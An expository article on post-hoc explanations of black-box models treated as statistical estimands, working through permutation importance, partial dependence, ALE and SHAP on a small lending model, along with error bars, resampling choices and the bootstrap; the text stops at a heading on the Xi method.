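# Explanations of black-box models as statistical estimators

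## Black-box models and the language of estimation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is a branch of machine learning that develops ways to find out how a model behaves and why it produces its outputs. Most of these models are black boxes. A black-box model returns an output for any input, but people cannot tell how it computes that output. For example, a person applying for credit can typically see their financial records and the credit score a program produces from them, but not how the program calculates the score. Rudin (2018) explains in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that some models are opaque because they are too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, and some because the companies that own them keep them secret.

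A model is a function f that takes an input x, made up of features such as age, income and number of past loans, and returns a number or a label, f(x). An algorithm chooses f from data during training, and f then stays fixed. A post-hoc explanation is an account of f produced after training, without changing f. A global explanation covers the whole function, and a local one covers a single output. Feature attribution, the most popular kind, scores each feature's importance. A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish all such methods from interpretable models, whose decision logic is explicit and small enough for a person to follow from the start. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but nobody yet knows how to build a large language model that way, so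 post-hoc methods are often the only ones available for many modern systems.

### The missing definition

Researchers in the field do not agree on what an explanation is. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, noted that each scientific community gives the word its own meaning. Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues (2021), in *XAI Handbook*, collected definitions from the literature that describe different types of object, including an interpretable approximation of a complex model, a collection of features that contributed to a decision, and a measure of how far a human observer can understand the reasons for a decision. There is no obvious way to say which of two explanations of different types is better. More recently, *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) proposed reserving the word for provably correct information that measurably helps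 a member of some target group to understand the thing explained.

Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By that count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but an error of that size would not eliminate the difference between them. The team also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 15 said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

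That last complaint follows from the missing definition. An answer is correct or incorrect relative to a question, and many explanation methods don't specify one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near one input. LIME's inventors never said which features it would be correct to highlight. The algorithm itself defines importance, so its output is right by construction. A rival algorithm could give a different answer and be right in the same sense. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, point out that feature attribution methods often give very different results for the same model, and conclude that they cannot all be formal versions of one intuitive idea of importance.

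COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race carried weight in the fitted model alongside age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objected that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may make no use of race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the journalists' model imitated the scores without reproducing the calculation. The dispute mixed the question of whether race enters the formula with the question of whether scores differ by race among people of similar age and criminal history. Such differences can arise through other inputs even if the formula doesn't include race, so an analysis that answers one question well may answer the other badly.

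In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) identifies four problems in the field. The first is the lack of a definition precise enough to turn into mathematics. The second is the lack of theoretical guarantees. For most popular methods, nobody has shown that the explanation exists as a well-defined quantity, that the algorithm finds it, or that more data brings the algorithm's answer closer to it. Third, there are no simple metrics of quality, so researchers rely on human judgment. They count an explanation of a cat-or-dog classifier as correct if it highlights the animal, although the classifier may rely on something unexpected that the explanation ought to reveal. Fourth, most methods return a single result with no indication of how much it would change with slightly different data. Ghidini treats the first problem as a root of the other three. If the quantity being estimated is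 undefined, nobody can prove convergence to it, measure the distance from it, or draw an error bar around it.

To remedy this, she defines an explanation as a quantity computed from a model and a distribution of inputs, and estimates that quantity from data. In a second view, an explanation is a simpler model, usually called a surrogate, that imitates the black box. Guidotti and colleagues instead describe an explanation as an interface between a decision maker and humans, and say it must be both accurate and comprehensible.

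### Estimand, estimator, estimate

Ghidini's proposal borrows its vocabulary from statistics, which a household income survey can illustrate. The question "How much does a typical American household earn?" doesn't specify what counts as income or what "typical" means. The U.S. Census Bureau defined both in advance for *Income in the United States*, its report on the year 2024. Income means money income before tax, excluding the value of benefits received as goods or services. The headline figure is the median, the income that half of all households exceed. These choices fix the *estimand*, the exact quantity that one wants to know. The estimand is a single number that would exist even if nobody ran a survey. Someone who wants to know what households have left to spend needs a different estimand, income after tax, which the Bureau estimates separately in an appendix.

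Since the Bureau cannot ask everybody, it draws a sample. An *estimator* is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at the estimand. The simplest rule here would be to sort the sampled households by income and report the middle income. The *estimate* is the rule's result for one sample, which for 2024 was $83,730. Statisticians often write θ for the estimand, T for the estimator and θ̂ = T(data) for the estimate. The distinction between estimator and estimate matters because usually nobody can tell whether a single estimate is near the truth, but one can study mathematically how the estimator performs over all the samples that might have been drawn.

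In an invented country, one third of households earn $30,000, one third $60,000 and one third $90,000. The estimand is the mean income, $60,000. The estimator is the average income of n households drawn independently at random. With n = 2, the estimate can range from $30,000 to $90,000.

An estimator's *bias* is its average result over all possible samples minus the estimand. Here the bias is zero because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

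*Variance* is the average squared distance between the estimator's result and its average result. With incomes in thousands of dollars, the variance is (30² + 0² + 30²)/3 = 600 for one household and 600/n for the average of n households. The square root of the variance is in the same units as income, and is about $17,300 for two households and $1,000 for six hundred.

An estimator is *consistent* if it converges to the estimand as the sample grows, as the random-sample average does. If the interviewers never reach the richest third, their average has a bias of −$15,000, which a larger sample does not remove. The variance still shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, so the estimates cluster more tightly around $45,000, and their small variance is easy to mistake for accuracy.

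A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, calculated by a rule that captures the estimand in a stated share of repeated samples. In the invented country, with six hundred randomly drawn households, the range from $1,960 below the estimate to $1,960 above it would capture the true mean in about 95 of every 100 surveys. The 95% describes the rule over many surveys; any given interval either contains the estimand or misses it. People often misread the 95% as the probability that their particular interval contains the true value, which Bordt and colleagues list among the common mistakes in applied statistics. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which households are drawn, so it doesn't cover the error that arises if interviewers skip the rich.

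The language of estimation limits what the U.S. Census Bureau can claim from its income survey. *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025) puts median household income for 2023 at $82,690 after adjustment for inflation, which is $1,040 less than for 2024, but reports that the two figures are not statistically different. The Bureau tests such changes at the 90% confidence level, according to a note to its *Median Household Income and Percent Change by Selected Characteristics*, and a difference of this size could too easily have come from the choice of households. The result is consistent with both a small rise and no rise.

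For a black-box model, inputs take the place of households, and some feature of the model's output takes the place of income. The population becomes the *input distribution*, the probabilities with which inputs occur or with which an analyst draws them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, extends the idea to the inside of neural networks, treating the records of a network's computations as the data and the explanation as the unknown to infer from them. An analyst with free access to a model has the practical advantage that it returns an output every time, whereas a household may refuse to answer.

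The analyst also has to specify what the estimand is about. *xplainfi* (2026), a paper describing a software package for measuring feature importance, distinguishes three targets: how one trained model uses its features, how much models from the same learning algorithm rely on them when the training data vary, and how the features relate to the true outcome. The third target concerns the *data-generating process*, which produces the inputs and the true outcomes. A model can represent this process poorly.

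### A model with eight possible inputs

A very small model allows every one of these ideas to be checked by hand. Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant as features x₁, x₂ and x₃, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. Each feature takes either value with equal chance, independently of the others, so all eight combinations are equally likely. The lender computes

f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃

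and approves the application when f is positive.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | f | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 | approve |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | approve |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | refuse |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | approve |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | approve |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −3 | refuse |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −5 | refuse |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | refuse |

The formula for f is given here, so f is a black box only in the sense that an outsider would submit applications and see nothing but the outputs. The eight outputs add up to 0, so their mean is 0. Their squares add up to 72, so their variance is 72/8 = 9. This variance measures the spread of the model's outputs across applicants and is a fixed property of f and the input distribution. It is not the variance of an estimator, because nothing has been estimated yet.

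The last term of the formula is an interaction. The product x₂x₃ is +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they differ, so the effect of x₃ depends on x₂. Changing x₃ from −1 to +1 raises f by 4 for an applicant with x₂ = +1 and lowers it by 4 for an applicant with x₂ = −1. The average change is 0 and the average size of the change is 4. Both figures are exact, so whether x₃ counts as important depends on which one we use. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that feature importance is a family of questions whose answers depend on what one means by relevance.

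With only eight inputs, anyone can answer such questions by submitting all eight and calculating the estimand directly, with no sampling error. One reason to estimate is that there can be too many inputs to submit. Thirty yes-or-no features allow more than a billion inputs, and a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels allows about 10²³⁶. The analyst then has to draw a sample and accept some uncertainty.

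The other reason, which can apply to even the smallest model, is that the input distribution may be unknown. Suppose that the three features always agree among the lender's real applicants, so that only the first and last rows of the table occur, equally often. Each feature is still +1 half the time, and the function f is unchanged, but the mean output is now (5 − 1)/2 = 2 instead of 0. An analyst who knows all eight outputs but has only a file of past applications must still estimate from that file how often each row occurs.

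## An explanation as a quantity computed from a model and its inputs

To measure how important a feature is, an analyst has to decide what to change, what to record and which inputs to average over. Ghidini gathers these decisions into one formula:

I_f(X_j) = E[ d( s_f(X_j), s_f(X̃_j) ) ]

Here X_j is the feature under study, capitalised because its value varies from input to input, and X̃_j is a disturbed version of it. The summary s_f is whatever the analyst records about the model's behaviour, such as its output. The function d measures the difference between the summaries before and after the disturbance, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The resulting *importance score* measures how much the model's output changes when the analyst disturbs one input feature.

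Statisticians have used such scores for decades and called them variable importance measures, and Ghidini acknowledges that the formula is not new. She proposes treating the score as the explanation.

The disturbance and the average can each be defined in more than one way. Ghidini's examples of a disturbance are adding random noise to the feature and shuffling its values among the inputs. She takes the average either over the feature's own values or over all the other features. Shuffling requires averaging over more than either of these, because the feature's old value, its new value and the other features all vary. The calculations below take the average over all three.

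### Exact scores for the lender's model

We return to the lender's model, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃, with all eight inputs equally likely. Let s_f be the output and d the squared difference. We disturb a feature by replacing its value with a new independent draw.

Half the time the new value of x₁ equals the old one and f stays the same. Otherwise 2x₁ changes by 4, which squares to 16, so the average squared change is 8. The score for x₃ is also 8, since 2x₂x₃ changes by 4 whenever x₃ changes sign. For x₂ the change depends on x₃. When x₃ = +1, the terms containing x₂ add up to 3x₂, and changing the sign of x₂ changes f by 6. When x₃ = −1, they add up to −x₂, and f changes by 2. The squares, 36 and 4, average 20, and halving that because half the draws leave x₂ unchanged gives 10. The scores are therefore 8, 10 and 8, and x₂ is the most important feature.

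With d as the absolute difference, x₁ and x₃ each score 4/2 = 2. The changes for x₂, 6 and 2, average 4, so it also scores 4/2 = 2 and all three features tie. Squaring put x₂ ahead only because it gives extra weight to large changes. Both sets of scores are exact and follow from Ghidini's formula. The formula gives "important" a precise meaning only after someone has chosen d, and a different choice can produce a different ranking.

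The choice of s_f can matter even more. Suppose the outcome the lender wants to predict is y = 2x₁, so x₂ and x₃ don't help predict it, and let s_f be the model's squared error. The error comes entirely from the terms x₂ + 2x₂x₃, which equal ±3 or ±1, so the mean squared error is 5. A fresh draw of x₃ leaves it at 5, because the new values predict y no better or worse than the old ones. The score for x₃ is therefore 0 when s_f is the squared error and 8 when it is the model's output. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses x₃ needs the score based on output, while the score based on error is more useful for deciding whether x₃ is worth collecting.

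### A functional of a function, a distribution and a point

Bordt and colleagues start from a more general idea. In ordinary statistics, the mean and the median each take a complicated object, a probability distribution, and reduce it to a number. They define a *statistic of a function* in the same spirit, as a rule F that takes a function f, a distribution D of inputs and a single input x, and returns a list of k numbers:

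F(f, D, x) ∈ ℝᵏ

Mathematicians call such a rule a *functional* because it takes in a whole function. A functional may not depend on everything it takes in. The slope of f at x doesn't depend on D, and the scores of 8, 10 and 8 don't depend on any one applicant. The nearest input to x that receives a different label, which is one form of counterfactual explanation, is also a functional. Bordt and colleagues think the definition covers most, if not all, local post-hoc methods. It also covers quantities that few people would call explanations, such as a model's error rate on new data and measures of its fairness.

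Some methods for neural networks, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, use the network's internal parameters, so two networks that compute the same f can receive different explanations. For these methods, Bordt and colleagues would replace f with the network's parameters.

Bordt and colleagues base their definition on what existing methods have in common, and they say explicitly that a method qualifies whether or not it is useful to anybody. Even a rule that returned the number 7 for every model would qualify. Ghidini instead requires the quantity to come with an estimator and with the theoretical guarantees that she finds missing from most popular methods. Her formula for importance scores is one way to meet that standard, but she would also accept variances, quantiles or whole probability distributions as explanations.

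### Which object is the explanation?

Ghidini uses the word "explanation" inconsistently. She first defines an explanation as an expected value, which she says estimators can then estimate. Later she writes that an explanation, or its estimator or estimate, is wrong if it fails to converge or is not close enough to the true value. But an expected value is a fixed number, so it cannot fail to converge to itself. Only an estimator can converge, and closeness to the true value is a property of a single estimate.

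Her argument makes most sense if we read the explanation as the estimand, the software as an estimator, and the scores or heat map on the screen as an estimate. Bordt and colleagues adopt a similar convention when they use "algorithm" to mean the function that the algorithm implements. *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) has separate notation for the estimand and the estimator. An explanation that depends on a model f and a distribution p is written g(x; f, p), and its estimator, which uses a table of data 𝕏 in place of p, is written ĝ(x; f, 𝕏).

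On this reading, two people who run the same program on different samples and get different scores have two estimates of the same explanation. If they use different definitions of d, they have different explanations, and more data will not make those explanations agree.

### Four popular methods as definitions

**Permutation importance** is the method closest to Ghidini's formula. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which average many decision trees. In the procedure Hooker and Mentch (2019) describe in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, the analyst shuffles one column of the data, runs the model on the altered table, and measures how much the model's loss (its error against the true outcomes) increases. Shuffling a long column amounts to replacing each value with an independent draw from the feature's overall distribution. If the loss is the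 squared error and the model predicts the true outcomes perfectly, the original loss is zero and the loss after shuffling is the squared change in the output. The estimands for the lender's model are then 8, 10 and 8 again.

**Partial dependence** returns a curve instead of a score. Its value at x is the average output when feature j equals x and the other features vary as they do in the population:

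PD_j(x) = E[ f(x, X₋ⱼ) ]

where X₋ⱼ stands for all features except j. To estimate it, the analyst sets the feature to x in every row of the data and averages the model's outputs. For the lender the curves are 2x₁, x₂ and 0. The curve for x₃ is flat because its effects average out to 0.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, produced the same effect with a trained model. They simulated 1,000 observations in which a feature X₂ raised the outcome when X₃ was positive and lowered it equally strongly when X₃ was negative. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was almost flat, although X₂ clearly affected the outcome. They therefore plotted a separate curve for each observation. For x₃ in the lender's model, such a plot would show rising lines for half the applicants and falling lines for the other half.

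**Accumulated local effects**, or ALE, also produce a curve. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, divides the feature's range into small intervals. For each interval he takes only the observations that fall inside it, moves the feature from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, and averages the resulting changes in the output. Adding up these averages from left to right gives the curve. For a smooth model the estimand is

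ALE_j(x) = ∫ E[ ∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z ] dz − constant

with the integral running from the bottom of the feature's range up to x. The vertical bar means "given that", so the average covers only inputs whose feature j is at z.

Taking differences within each observation keeps the other features from distorting the result. If f = x₁ + x₂² and the two features rise together, averaging the output over inputs with similar x₁ would mix the effect of x₂ into the curve for x₁. In Apley's method, x₂² is the same at both ends of the interval and cancels, leaving a straight line for x₁. The method is much less useful for yes-or-no features, like the lender's, because there are no small intervals to move across.

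**SHAP** explains one output at a time. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payment among the members of a team, to features. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, give the definition. For a set u of features, let v(u) be the average output when the features in u keep the values they have in input x and the rest vary. With d features in total, the share of feature j is

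φ_j(x) = Σ_u [ |u|! (d − |u| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(u ∪ {j}) − v(u) ]

where the sum covers every set u that doesn't contain j, and |u| is the number of features in it. The weights come from imagining that the analyst learns the features one after another in random order, and φ_j is the average change in the expected output at the moment when x_j becomes known.

The applicant with three yeses has an output of 5. Learning x₃ raises the expected output by 2 if x₂ is already known and doesn't change it otherwise. In a random order, x₂ comes before x₃ half the time, so φ₃ = 1. The three shares are 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 5, the difference between this applicant's output and the average output of 0. For an applicant with yes, no, yes, whose output is −1, the shares are 2, −2 and −1.

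A global SHAP score combines these shares across applicants. Zhu and Apley point out that a plain average is useless because the positive and negative shares cancel, so analysts usually average the absolute values or the squares.

| Method | Summary of the model | Comparison | Inputs in the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | loss against true outcomes | shuffled feature against original | all inputs, with the new value drawn from the feature's overall distribution | one number per feature |
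| Partial dependence | output | none built in; the reader compares heights on the curve | all values of the other features | a curve |
| ALE | output | two ends of a small interval | inputs that fall in the interval | a curve |
| SHAP | average output given some known features | x_j known against x_j unknown | values of the unknown features, and orders of learning | one signed number per feature, for one input |

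For the lender's model with independent features, each definition yields exact figures.

| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared change in output after a fresh draw | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Mean absolute change in output after a fresh draw | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a fresh draw reverses the decision | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Rise in partial dependence from −1 to +1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2 | 1 | 1 |

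Depending on the row, x₂ ranks first, x₁ ranks first, or neither does. The table has no sampling error, so the differences between rows come entirely from the definitions.

### The input distribution is part of the definition

An explanation, like the lender's mean output, can change when only the input distribution changes. Suppose that three quarters of the applicants, instead of half, have x₂ = +1, and that the features are still independent. The partial dependence curve for x₃, which was flat, now rises from −0.5 to 1.5 because applicants for whom x₃ raises the output outnumber the others. Baniecki and colleagues proved that if the model's outputs never exceed B in absolute value, no point on the curve can move by more than 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities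 that the two distributions assign to the same event. Here B is 5 and the distance is 1/4, so the limit is 2.5, and the largest actual shift is 1.5.

When features depend on each other, the score can depend on how the analyst draws new values. Suppose that x₃ always equals x₂ among the lender's applicants, while x₁ remains independent of both. *Free resampling* draws the new x₃ from its overall distribution, ignoring x₂. The score is still 8, but half of the draws create an applicant whose x₂ and x₃ differ, and no such applicant exists. *Conditional resampling* draws the new x₃ from its distribution among applicants with the same x₂. The new value then always equals the old one, so the score is 0.

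A second model, g = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2, shows where the 8 comes from. It doesn't contain x₃. When x₃ equals x₂, the product x₂x₃ is always 1, so f and g give the same output for every applicant who can occur, and no file of past applications could distinguish them. The scores, with squared differences, are as follows.

| Model and resampling | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, free | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| g, free | 8 | 2 | 0 |
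| f, conditional | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| g, conditional | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Free resampling correctly distinguishes a model that contains x₃ from one that doesn't, by testing the models on applicants who never appear. Conditional resampling tests them only on real applicants, so it cannot distinguish f from g. It also gives x₂ a score of 0 in both models, although the output for real applicants varies with x₂.

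### Forced extrapolation

The lender's formula is simple enough to have a definite meaning for impossible applicants, but a trained model's behaviour on impossible inputs may be close to arbitrary, because no training data constrained it. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that uses pregnancy status and gender as features. If the analyst shuffles pregnancy status, the model must make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

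They tested the consequences on simulated data with ten features, whose outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had equal weights. When all features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. They then gave the first two features a correlation parameter of 0.9, without changing any weights. In the random forests and neural networks, permutation importance now ranked those two above the other three with equal weights, and often above a feature with a larger weight. The ranking from the linear models stayed correct because the outcome was linear in the features, so the fitted models had the right shape outside the data as well.

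A smaller simulation shows the mechanism. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. Where there was data, the forest's predictions varied with x₁ and hardly at all with x₂. There was no data where one feature was high and the other low, so each tree predicted an average of nearby data, and its splits determined which data that was. The predictions there varied with both features. Shuffling x₂ moved many points into these regions, so x₂ received importance even though the outcome didn't depend on it.

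Whether x₂ deserved any importance depends on what the score is meant to describe. The fitted forest responds to x₂ in the corners where there are no data, so the score describes the fitted function accurately. It is misleading about the data-generating process and about how the forest responds to inputs that actually occur. Hooker and Mentch judge the scores by the known weights in the simulation, which is the right standard for a scientist who wants to learn about the world from the model. But an auditor who fears that someone will submit strange inputs may want to know how the forest behaves in the corners.

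Partial dependence has the same weakness, because it combines each value of the feature with every observed setting of the others. Apley fitted a decision tree to 200 points scattered closely around the line x₂ = x₁, whose outcome was x₁ + x₂². At low values of x₁ the partial dependence curve was far too high, because it included predictions for high values of x₂ that never occurred there. The ALE curve stayed close to the truth. ALE still requires judgement when features interact. For f = x₁x₂, where the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the partial dependence of x₁ is 0 everywhere and its ALE curve is ρ(x₁² − 1). Apley says it is unclear which of the two is more meaningful.

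SHAP can use either a conditional average or free sampling for the unknown features in v(u). Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. According to Zhu and Apley, they considered the conditional average as the definition but focused on free sampling in their computational procedure. The two give the same quantity when the features are independent, but when the features are dependent, the procedure estimates a different quantity from the one defined. A larger sample then brings the estimate closer to that different quantity, not to the defined one.

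### Two known sensitivity indices

Engineers who study computer simulations have long used the *total index*, also known as the total Sobol' index. It is the variance in the output that remains, on average, after one fixes every feature except j:

τ_j = E[ Var( f(X) | X₋ⱼ ) ]

For the lender's model with independent features, the total indices are 4, 5 and 4, each half the corresponding importance score. The scores are twice as large because the mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. The indices add up to 13, more than the output's variance of 9, because the interaction between x₂ and x₃ contributes 4 and counts towards both features' indices.

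Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, extended this link to dependent features. They assume squared error and a model that predicts perfectly. Under conditional resampling, permutation importance equals twice the total index. Under free resampling, it equals twice an index that Verdinelli and Wasserman had defined, which is zero if and only if the model doesn't depend on the feature. In the case where x₃ copies x₂, the first index is 0 for x₃ and the second is 4. Both versions of permutation importance therefore have a precise estimand. The assumption of perfect prediction is strong, though, and without it a score based on error can be far from one based on output, as the example with y = 2x₁ shows.

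Borgonovo and colleagues favour the conditional version and propose a way to approximate it. They rescale each feature to follow a normal distribution, predict it from all the others, shuffle only the part that the others don't predict, and then undo the rescaling. The altered data provably have the same distribution as the original data if the rescaled features are jointly normal, which may not be true of real data.

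They tested the method on a dataset of Boston house values, using a linear regression with interaction terms. With free shuffling, the share of land zoned for large lots ranked first, with a score of about 220. That is larger than the mean squared difference between the values of two randomly chosen houses, which is about 169 (twice the variance of about 84). With restricted shuffling, the score fell to about 0.72, and property tax and highway access became the leading features. SHAP values for the same model were just as strange. One house had a value of 8.8 and a predicted value of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, yet its SHAP value for property tax was 448, and some of the predictions used to compute it were near −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model.

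### The price of conditional resampling

Conditional resampling avoids impossible inputs but shrinks the scores of correlated features. Zhu and Apley derive this effect for a linear model with weights β and two standard normal features with correlation ρ. The total index of the first feature is β₁²(1 − ρ²), which approaches zero as ρ approaches 1, however large the weight. Borgonovo and colleagues found the same effect in the exact values they computed for the ten-feature simulation. Raising the correlation parameter of the first two features from 0 to 0.9 cut their importance from 0.167 to 0.033. A feature with half their weight then scored higher, at 0.044.

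Conditional SHAP can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. If a linear model uses only the first of two features with correlation ρ, the unused feature's mean squared SHAP value is ρ²β₁²/4. As ρ approaches 1, the two features' shares of the credit become equal. In the lender's case, conditional SHAP would divide the credit for x₂ in model g equally between x₂ and x₃, even though g doesn't use x₃.

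Hooker and Mentch accept the shrinkage, while Zhu and Apley consider it as serious a problem as extrapolation. Much of their disagreement comes from asking different questions. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch showed that conditional resampling gives the same score, up to a constant factor and a small error, as removing the feature and training a new model without it. A low score means that the other features can replace the one removed. A lender who wants to shorten the application form can use this score, and can drop x₃ if it always equals x₂. Zhu and Apley want to know how strongly the existing function responds to each feature, so for them a score that falls to zero because of a correlation in the data is wrong. Their own measure adds up small changes along paths that stay close to the data, as ALE does, to avoid both extrapolation and shrinkage.

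For correlated features, Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and retrain the model. Even without retraining, resampling features together can reveal an effect that does not appear in their separate scores. If the analyst redraws x₂ and x₃ as a pair from the real applicants, the output changes by 2 half the time, and the pair scores 2, while each feature alone scores 0. Ghidini's formula covers this case because she allows X_j to be a group of features.

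## Convergence, error bars and the sources of error

The scores of 8, 10 and 8 for the lender's model came from working through every possible case. An outsider who doesn't know the formula has to estimate them, and the estimates have three sources of error. Random probing adds error because the analyst tries only some of the possible inputs and disturbances. Finite data add error because a file of past applicants matches the input distribution only roughly. The training run can also be a source of error, because the same learning algorithm would have produced a different model from different data. More computing reduces only the error from random probing.

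### Random probing

Suppose the outsider knows that the eight inputs are equally likely and wants the score for x₁. They draw an applicant at random, say the one with three yeses, and submit the application, which returns 5. Then they toss a coin for the new value of x₁. If it is no, the altered application returns 1 and the squared change is 16; otherwise the squared change is 0. They repeat this n times, independently, and average the squared changes D₁, …, Dₙ:

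Î = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n

By the law of large numbers, Î converges to the expected value of one draw, which is the score itself. The central limit theorem describes the error along the way. If a single draw has standard deviation σ (the square root of its variance), then for large n the error of Î is approximately normal with standard deviation σ/√n, called the standard error. The interval

Î ± 1.96 σ/√n

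therefore contains the true score in about 95% of repetitions. The outsider doesn't know σ either, and substitutes the standard deviation of the squared changes they observed.

For x₁ the squared change is 0 or 16 with equal chance, so σ = 8. For x₂ it is 0 half the time, 36 a quarter of the time and 4 a quarter of the time, so σ = √228, or about 15.1. With 100 draws for each feature, exactly correct estimates would have intervals of 8 ± 1.6 and 10 ± 3.0, which are too wide to separate the two features.

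An interval around the difference between two features' scores is a better way to compare them. With independent draws for each feature, the variances add, so the half-width is 1.96 √((64 + 228)/n), where n is the number of draws per feature. The half-width is 3.3 at 100 draws and falls below the true gap of 2 at 281. Even at 281 draws, the interval includes zero about half the time, because the estimated gap is often smaller than 2. Excluding zero in 80% of repetitions takes about 573 draws per feature.

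A better estimator needs far fewer draws. Half of the draws above leave the feature unchanged, so the outsider could instead reverse it every time and take half the squared change. This estimates the same quantity, but x₁ now gives exactly 8 on every draw, and x₂ gives 18 or 2, with a standard deviation of 8. About 62 draws then bring the half-width for x₂ down to 2.

Ghidini recommends applying the two theorems to the average in this way, and leaves proofs that her explanations' estimators are approximately normal to future work. Approximate normality already follows from the central limit theorem when the estimator is a plain average of independent draws. Several estimators below are not plain averages and need a longer proof.

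### When the conditions fail

The interval is valid only if the draws are independent. Suppose a programming error records every draw ten times, so that 100 results contain only 10 independent ones. The formula still gives a standard error of 0.8 for x₁, but the correct figure is 8/√10, or about 2.5. Real data often have a milder version of this problem, for example when several rows come from the same person.

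The interval also requires the squared changes to have finite variance. The lender's do, because they never exceed 36. Suppose instead that a model's output is proportional to income, and that the probability of an income above t falls like 1/t³. The expected squared change is finite, so the score exists and the estimates converge to it. But the variance of the squared change depends on the expected fourth power of income, which is infinite. A few enormous incomes dominate the estimate, and an interval calculated from a sample without them is too narrow. If the probability falls only like 1/t², the expected squared change is itself infinite and there is no finite score to estimate.

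A sample variance of zero is also a warning. If disturbing a feature changes the output in one case out of 10,000, then 100 draws will almost certainly all return 0, and the formula gives 0 ± 0. Yet 100 zeros are compatible with a feature that changes the output in up to about 3% of cases.

### Error guarantees for Shapley estimates

The central limit theorem is an approximation for any fixed number of draws. Some recent work on Shapley values gives bounds that hold for every sample size. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which pieces of context to keep, analyses the simplest estimator. The analyst draws M random orders of the d features, records how much each feature adds when it becomes known, and averages. If no single contribution exceeds B in absolute value, then with probability at least 1 − δ every feature's estimate is within

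B √( 2 ln(2d/δ) / M ) + 2ε

of its true value. Here ε is the largest error in the value function v, the average output given some known features.

For the applicant with three yeses, no contribution exceeds 3. With 1,000 orders and δ = 0.05, the first term of the bound is 0.29. A normal interval for x₃ alone would have a half-width of about 0.06. The bound is wider because it holds in the worst case and for all the features at once. If the values of v were wrong by up to 0.5, the second term would add 1, and more random orders would not reduce it.

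KernelSHAP estimates all the shares together by fitting a weighted regression to the values of sets chosen at random from the 2ᵈ possible sets of d features. According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), a number of samples of order d log⁴ d is enough to keep the remaining error terms from outgrowing the main one, and LeverageSHAP, a related method, needs only order d log² d. Because the constants are unspecified, these results describe how the number of samples grows with the number of features, but not how many samples a particular analysis needs.

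Sampling each set at most once also reduces the error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) does this for KernelSHAP and adapts the bootstrap, described next, to this kind of sampling. Apart from the ε term above, all of these results treat the model and the value function as given.

### Finite data and the bootstrap

The partial dependence curve for x₃ rises by four times the mean of x₂, which is 0 in the population. An analyst with a file of only 100 applicants instead gets four times the average of x₂ in that file, an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.4. The analyst can run the model on every row without random probing, so a second run gives the same answer. Only data on more applicants would make the estimate more accurate.

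The *bootstrap* estimates such errors when there is no convenient formula. The analyst treats the file as the population, draws 100 rows from it with replacement, so that some rows repeat and others are left out, and recalculates the explanation. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results serves as the interval. If 56 of the 100 applicants have x₂ = +1, the estimated rise is 0.48 and the bootstrap interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.3, so the data are consistent with a flat curve.

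The same procedure works for a ranking or for the gap between two scores. Resampling cannot add kinds of applicant that are missing from the file, and if all hundred values are zero, every resample will be all zeros too. It also does not protect against bias in the estimator, which matters for the next method.

### The Xi method

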